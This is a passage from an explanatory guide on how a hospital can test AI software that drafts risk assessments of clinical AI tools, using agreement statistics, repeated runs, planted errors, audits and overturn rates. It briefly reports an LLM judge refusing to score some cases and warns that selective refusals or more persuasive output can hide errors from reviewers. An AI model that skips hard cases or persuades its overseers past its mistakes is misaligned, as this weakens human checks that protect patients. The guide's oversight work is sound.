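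Many teams skip the separate scores and agree on a number in a meeting. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes eight risk assessments in a Finnish children's hospital where the teams used only consensus scores, so nobody can now tell how far the members differed. The two physicists in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* scored independently, but the team did not formally record their differences.

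A practical reference set would include every expert's original score, the revised score and the reason for any large difference. The hospital can then mark each answer as agreed, disputed or impossible to decide from the file. It should count the software as wrong when the software's score contradicts an agreed answer. For disputed answers, it is fairer to check whether the software's score falls within the experts' range, and to report those cases separately.

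This takes a lot of staff time. Each Finnish assessment took two to four hours of meetings, and the department dropped seven of 19 proposed assessments because staff were too busy. If three experts each spent five hours on 20 complete vendor files, the reference set would take 300 hours. To save time, the set could consist of single findings with the relevant pages attached, plus a few complete files to test for missing hazards.

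Language models are a poor substitute for the missing experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that when models played several experts estimating risks, the simulated experts differed from each other less than human experts did. The paper notes that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity, and a hospital that used such a panel could not tell which.

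### Cohen's kappa and a case of 100 tools

Once it has a reference set, a hospital might simply count how often the software and the experts agree. Simple agreement can flatter the software when most tools are low risk. Suppose software and an expert panel separately decide whether each of 100 tools is high risk, with these invented results:

| | Panel: high risk | Panel: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
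| Software: high risk | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Software: not high risk | 7 | 79 | 86 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The software and the panel agree on 8 + 79 = 87 tools, or 87%. But software that called every tool low risk would agree with the panel on 85 without detecting any high-risk tools.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

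The software rates 14% of tools high and the panel rates 15% high. If their ratings were unrelated, both would say "high" for 0.14 × 0.15 = 2.1% of tools and both would say "not high" for 0.86 × 0.85 = 73.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 75.2%, and

kappa = (0.87 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.48

Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.48 as moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a committee, the most important number in the table is probably the 7 in the lower left corner. The software missed seven of the 15 tools the panel rated high-risk (47%), and under selective review a specialist might never have seen those seven.

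#### What kappa leaves out

Kappa treats both raters alike, so it does not distinguish a missed danger from a false alarm. Suppose instead that the panel rated eight tools high and the software rated those eight and 13 others high. Agreement would again be 87%, kappa would be 0.49, and the software would have missed nothing. If the two swapped ratings, so that the panel rated 21 tools high and the software only eight of them, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the software would miss 13 of the 21.

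Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when a category is rare. Suppose two raters assess 100 tools. They agree that one is high risk and 95 are not, and each rates as high risk two tools that the other does not. They agree on 96% of the tools, but kappa is only 0.31. A hospital should therefore publish the whole table, along with the share of high-risk tools missed and the share of other tools wrongly flagged.

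The miss rate is uncertain too, because only 15 of the 100 tools were high risk. Missing seven of those 15 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 21% to 73%. Adding more high-risk cases to the reference set would narrow that range, but it would also change the overall agreement and kappa, which would no longer describe the hospital's usual mix of tools.

Even the 79 tools in the lower right corner call for some caution. The software and the panel reached the same answer on them, but both may have overlooked the same hazard.

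#### When another statistic fits better

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. Risk tiers are ordered, and a disagreement between low and high matters more than one between low and medium. Weighted kappa accounts for this. With three tiers and linear weights, a one-tier disagreement counts half as much as a two-tier disagreement. The hospital should check these weights against its own rules before using them. If only medium-risk and high-risk tools go to a specialist, rating a medium-risk tool low is a serious error, even though the ratings differ by only one tier.

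Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters, with ordered or unordered ratings, and with missing data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compared the grades two language models gave to AI answers with the grades two people gave to a sample of the same answers. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, but one model refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If refusals are most common for dangerous or unclear cases, leaving those cases out makes the software look better than it is. A hospital should report the number of refusals and send those cases to a person.

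An intraclass correlation suits numerical estimates where equal steps mean equal amounts, such as the percentage of notes that contain an error. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the cases. One version measures only consistency, and another measures absolute agreement. If a panel estimates error rates of 2%, 4% and 6% for three tools and the software estimates 5%, 7% and 9%, the consistency version is a perfect 1, while the absolute version is about 0.47. The absolute version is right when a fixed cut-off decides what happens next. Severity scores from 1 to 10 are only ranks, so the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha is usually safer for them.

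#### Seven raters and two governance guides

The choice of statistic affected a study that resembled the work of a governance committee. In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (2026), seven experts separately rated that guide and a South Korean government guideline on seven dimensions, from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive). They then discussed every difference until they agreed on a score.

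The paper reports a Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, of 0.64 for the US guide and 0.47 for the Korean one. Applying the standard formula to the published ratings gives about 0.49 and 0.43, and the paper does not explain the difference. Readers can notice it only because the researchers published all the individual ratings, which is a good reason for hospitals to keep their own.

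Fleiss kappa also ignores the order of the scores, so a split between 3 and 5 counts the same as a split between 4 and 5. For the US guide, raters never differed by more than one point. On the Korean guideline's core principles, however, two raters gave a 3 and five gave a 5. The agreed score was 5, and someone who saw only that score would not know that two of the seven raters had considered the principles well short of comprehensive.

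### Measuring each kind of error separately

A single agreement figure may not show which way the software errs. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which tested VERA-MH, an automated method for checking how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Three clinicians separately rated each of 90 simulated conversations with chatbots on five aspects of safety, and language models rated the same conversations with the same scoring guide.

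The three clinicians' ratings formed the reference set. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 items, two agreed on 113, and a psychologist settled the one item on which all three differed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge (GPT-4o) and the clinicians' majority rating.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with each clinician separately, which gave 1,350 pairs of ratings. In 61 pairs (4.5%), GPT-4o gave a better rating to behaviour that the clinician considered potentially very harmful. In 53 pairs (3.9%), it made the opposite error. Both rates look small because most of the ratings did not involve serious harm. Clinicians gave the most harmful rating about 323 times, and GPT-4o understated the harm in roughly 19% of those cases. It overstated the harm in about 6% of the cases that clinicians considered safe or only slightly flawed.

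A hospital that chooses a judge by overall agreement might not get the model that detects the most high-harm behaviour. Of the four models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most closely with the clinicians' majority (alpha 0.82) but detected the smallest share of high-harm behaviour, 77.4%. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but detected the largest share, 84.9%. The differences in alpha could be due to chance.

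The conversations were artificial, and all the authors work at Spring Health, the mental health company that publishes VERA-MH's code. The study therefore provides little evidence of how software would rate vendor documents. Its way of reporting errors would also be useful to a hospital, which needs to know how many serious hazards its software under-rates.

#### Agreement by category

Reliability can also vary with the type of risk. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had three language models judge 1,200 answers to patients' questions for six kinds of risky language. The ordered form of Krippendorff's alpha for the severity ratings varied widely:

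| Category | Alpha among the three judges |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicines, such as insulin | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that doses are easy to recognise from the wording, such as a number followed by "mg", while the last two categories require clinical judgement. A judge can easily spot the word "insulin" but must then decide whether the answer gives an instruction about it or only background. Rarity may also have lowered some of the figures, as it does with kappa.

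The overall risk score had an alpha of 0.48, which doesn't represent either the categories with high agreement or those with low agreement. Doshi measured only agreement among models, and clinicians had not yet rated the answers. Even the alpha of 0.71 for doses therefore shows only that the ratings were reliable, not whether they were valid.

Agreement between human reviewers also varies with what they are judging. In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had physicians use a new checklist to judge bias in 16 studies of medical chatbots, with two physicians per study. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 overall, 0.86 on how a study chose its questions, and only 0.30 on how it selected the chatbot's answers.

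Before testing, Ye and colleagues set a standard of more than 80% agreement and a kappa of at least 0.60. A hospital should also write down its limits before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The software in the 100-tool case would meet their agreement threshold but not their kappa threshold. A limit on missed high-risk tools matters more than either threshold, and the hospital should set one for each important type of hazard.

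### A sequence of four tests

The following tests are ordered from least to most effort. Repeated runs come first because they need only the software and a few files, so a hospital can find out whether a product is unstable before it asks clinicians for their time. Later tests involve the reviewers, and the last one takes place after the hospital has started to rely on the process.

#### Repeated runs

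In a repeated run, testers give the software the same file several times and compare the results. They should start a new session each time, so that nothing carries over, and record the software version automatically.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested ChatGPT for use by ethics committees that review medical research. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a Japanese trial protocol and consent form and ran each task ten times. Both models extracted the trial's design, risks and benefits correctly every time. GPT-4o extracted the trial's objectives and background with full accuracy in eight of ten runs, and GPT-4 did so in three. Their answers in the other runs were partly accurate.

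The researchers nevertheless rated GPT-4's reproducibility on that task as "high". Their rule required at least eight of ten outputs to match the protocol fully or partly. It compared each output with the protocol, not with the other outputs, so it measured a lenient form of accuracy rather than reproducibility. Ten summaries that each left out a different minor detail would pass. A hospital should compare the runs with each other and count how often a hazard, a score or the tier changes.

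The same study shows how instructions can produce consistency. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to list the benefits to participants, it listed between three and eight. With a customised prompt that named the sections to read, it listed the same two in all ten runs. That suits a standard form, but if the protocol had described a benefit or risk in another section, GPT-4o could have missed it every time. The study used one fictional protocol, one person to judge the output and models that are now old, so its accuracy figures are of little use to a hospital today.

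Running the assessment several times shows how much a single draft can leave out. If a hazard appears in seven of ten runs, about 30% of single drafts will omit it. Merging three runs would reduce the chance of omitting it to about 3% if the omissions were independent, though reviewers would have more duplicates to remove.

Testers can then change the input slightly. Fukataki and colleagues got more stable output after they converted complicated PDF files to Word and standardised the headings, so a hospital should test the formats its vendors send. It should also change one important fact and check that the score moves in the right direction. For example, the risk should not fall when the file is changed to say that clinicians no longer read the scribe's drafts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with task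 difficulty, but the models' estimates sometimes did not.

#### A parallel run

In a parallel run, the hospital continues to decide on tools by unaided review while the software assesses the same tools. The panel must not see the automated findings, for the same reason that reviewers record independent first ratings.

One group of reviewers should assess each tool unaided, while a second group checks and corrects the software's draft as they would in practice. The hospital can then compare the unaided assessment, the raw automated draft and the draft after human review. Software that misses many hazards could still be useful if reviewers working with it find more hazards than the unaided group, but it could be harmful if they find fewer. The two groups should swap roles halfway through so that a difference in skill between them does not decide the result.

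When the panel's assessment differs from the software's, the panel may be wrong, so other experts should examine each disputed finding without knowing where it came from. The hospital should also record the hours each method took, including corrections, since it probably bought the software to save time.

Small hospitals will find this slow. A hospital that assesses 12 new tools a month needs more than eight months to reach 100, and only about 15 of those might be high risk. Using past assessments can shorten the test, provided the reviewers did not work on them and the software has no access to the old results.

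#### Planted errors

A parallel run cannot reveal a hazard everyone overlooked, and the hospital cannot control which errors reviewers see. A planted error is a known mistake that testers put into an assessment to see whether reviewers catch it. In the AI scribe's file, testers might cite a test the vendor never ran, lower a severity score from 8 to 3, or delete the hazard of interpreters' mistakes. The best errors to plant are copies of those the software made in the earlier tests.

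Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted errors. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. If they missed 10% of such errors in the long run, they would catch 30 in a row with a probability of 0.9^30, or about 4%. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, testers look for the rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

(1 − miss rate)^30 = 0.05, so miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

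The 95% upper bound on the share of errors missed is about 10%. When reviewers catch every error, dividing 3 by the number of errors approximates this bound. To lower it to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59 errors, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299.

The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the 30 consisted of six errors of each of five types, a reviewer who caught all six omissions could still miss up to 39% of omissions in general. If one excellent reviewer caught all 30 errors, that would also show little about her colleagues.

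Testers must count false alarms as well as caught errors, because a reviewer who rejected every finding would catch every planted error. They should mix the planted errors with correct findings and keep the errors fairly rare, since reviewers who find a mistake on every page will become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Testers can fairly tell reviewers that tests take place without saying which assessments contain planted errors.

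Planted errors can test the whole process too. The tester puts a false claim into the first draft and follows it through to the version the committee would sign. If the final summary still includes the claim, the process has failed, even if a reviewer corrected it earlier. One person outside the review must keep a list of all planted errors and remove any that remain before the committee makes a real decision.

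#### Audits in use

People may review less carefully once the tests are over and the work has become routine. To check for this, experts can audit a sample of approved assessments by redoing them from the original files, without seeing the earlier findings. The audit can include the random review of low-tier tools, but it should also cover high-risk tools and assessments completed in the busiest weeks.

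Safety incidents provide another check. When something goes wrong with an AI tool, the auditor should see whether the assessment listed that hazard. If the hazard was listed with a sensible score and an executive accepted the risk, the incident may be one the hospital knowingly risked. If it was missing, the auditor can trace whether the software omitted it, a reviewer deleted it or nobody had thought of it.

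An incident log with few entries is weak evidence that the assessments are good, because staff do not report every incident. In Shebl and colleagues' study, the teams expected most of the failures they scored to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The incident database alone could not show whether the teams were too pessimistic or the reports covered only a fraction of the events.

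### Why a low overturn rate is ambiguous

The overturn rate is the share of automated findings that reviewers change or reject. It is a convenient measure of quality because hospitals can calculate it from their normal records, but a low rate might mean either that the software is seldom wrong or that reviewers seldom check its findings.

Suppose that software produces 1,000 findings at each of two hospitals, and reviewers at each hospital overturn 20 of them. In the first hospital, 20 findings were wrong and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, 100 were wrong and the reviewers caught one in five. Both hospitals report an overturn rate of 2%, but 80 errors remain in the second hospital's assessments.

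Planted errors help to show whether reviewers overturn few findings because the software is accurate or because they miss its errors. If reviewers catch 20% of planted errors and correctly overturn 2% of real findings, the software's true error rate is probably nearer 10% (0.02 / 0.2). This estimate is rough because it assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

A high overturn rate is also hard to interpret. The software may be poor, the reviewers may be too suspicious, or most of their changes may only improve the wording. The hospital should separate changes of style from changes to a claim, a score or a recommendation, and have someone check whether the reviewer was right in a sample of overturned findings. It should not set a target for the rate, because reviewers could meet it by changing findings that were fine.

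If the rate at which reviewers disagree with the software falls from 8% to 2% over a year while the software stays the same, they may have stopped checking. Planting some errors in its findings would test this. If the rate falls immediately after an update, the software may have improved, but its findings may also have become more persuasive.

### When to test again

Test results apply to one version of the software, one set of instructions and one group of reviewers. Bentley and colleagues state that their results reflect an earlier version of VERA-MH and that updated versions need outside validation. A hospital should decide in advance which changes require a new test.

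| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The language model, its prompt or its settings | Repeated runs and the whole reference set, then planted errors in the new drafts |
| The format or language of vendors' files, or the type of tool under review | Repeated runs on the new material and new cases for the reference set |
| The scoring scale or the rules for tiers | New expert scores for the reference set, then the software |
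| Many new reviewers or a much higher workload | Planted errors |
| A serious incident involving an unlisted hazard | An audit of similar tools and a search for the cause |
| A result outside the limits set beforehand | The step that failed, after someone has corrected it |

The experts who compared the US and Korean guides found in a pilot that their scoring system needed two more dimensions. They were right to discard all the pilot scores and rate both documents again from the start, since keeping the old scores would have mixed two different measurements.

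Vendors may change a model without telling the hospital. Running the same 20 files through the model every month would reveal many such changes with little work, but it would miss changes that affect only other kinds of file. Some retesting should also follow a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, because reviewers' habits can shift even when nothing else has changed.

The hospital also needs a rule for what to do until a failed step is fixed. If the software fails, people can go back to writing assessments without it. If the reviewers miss too many planted errors, the hospital could require a second reviewer for high-risk tools and recheck the first reviewer's recent approvals. Making no changes until the next committee meeting would let more wrong assessments through.

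### Who should run the tests

The vendor can supply technical records and its own test results, but it should not choose the cases or grade the answers. It has an interest in a good score, and if it sees the reference set, it can adjust the product to those cases. The team that bought the software has a similar interest.

A hospital's quality department or internal audit team could run the tests, with help from clinicians and someone who understands the statistics. The clinicians who write the reference answers should not also be the reviewers under test. Ye and colleagues kept the four physicians who tested their checklist out of the meeting that settled its wording, although two had commented on an earlier draft. In the comparison of governance guides, nobody rated a document they had written or directly governed. Bentley and colleagues excluded the answers of one of their six raters from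 their analysis of how realistic the simulated patients were, because that rater had helped to design them.

A small hospital without enough independent people to run planted-error tests could exchange files with a neighbouring hospital, so that each runs the tests for the other.

The results should go directly to the governance committee and to whoever can suspend the software, not through the executive who sponsored it. Reviewers should receive their own results privately, with the errors they missed and the pages that would have revealed them. If managers used the results to punish reviewers, they would have a reason to warn each other about planted errors, and the hospital would lose its best measure of how carefully reviewers check.
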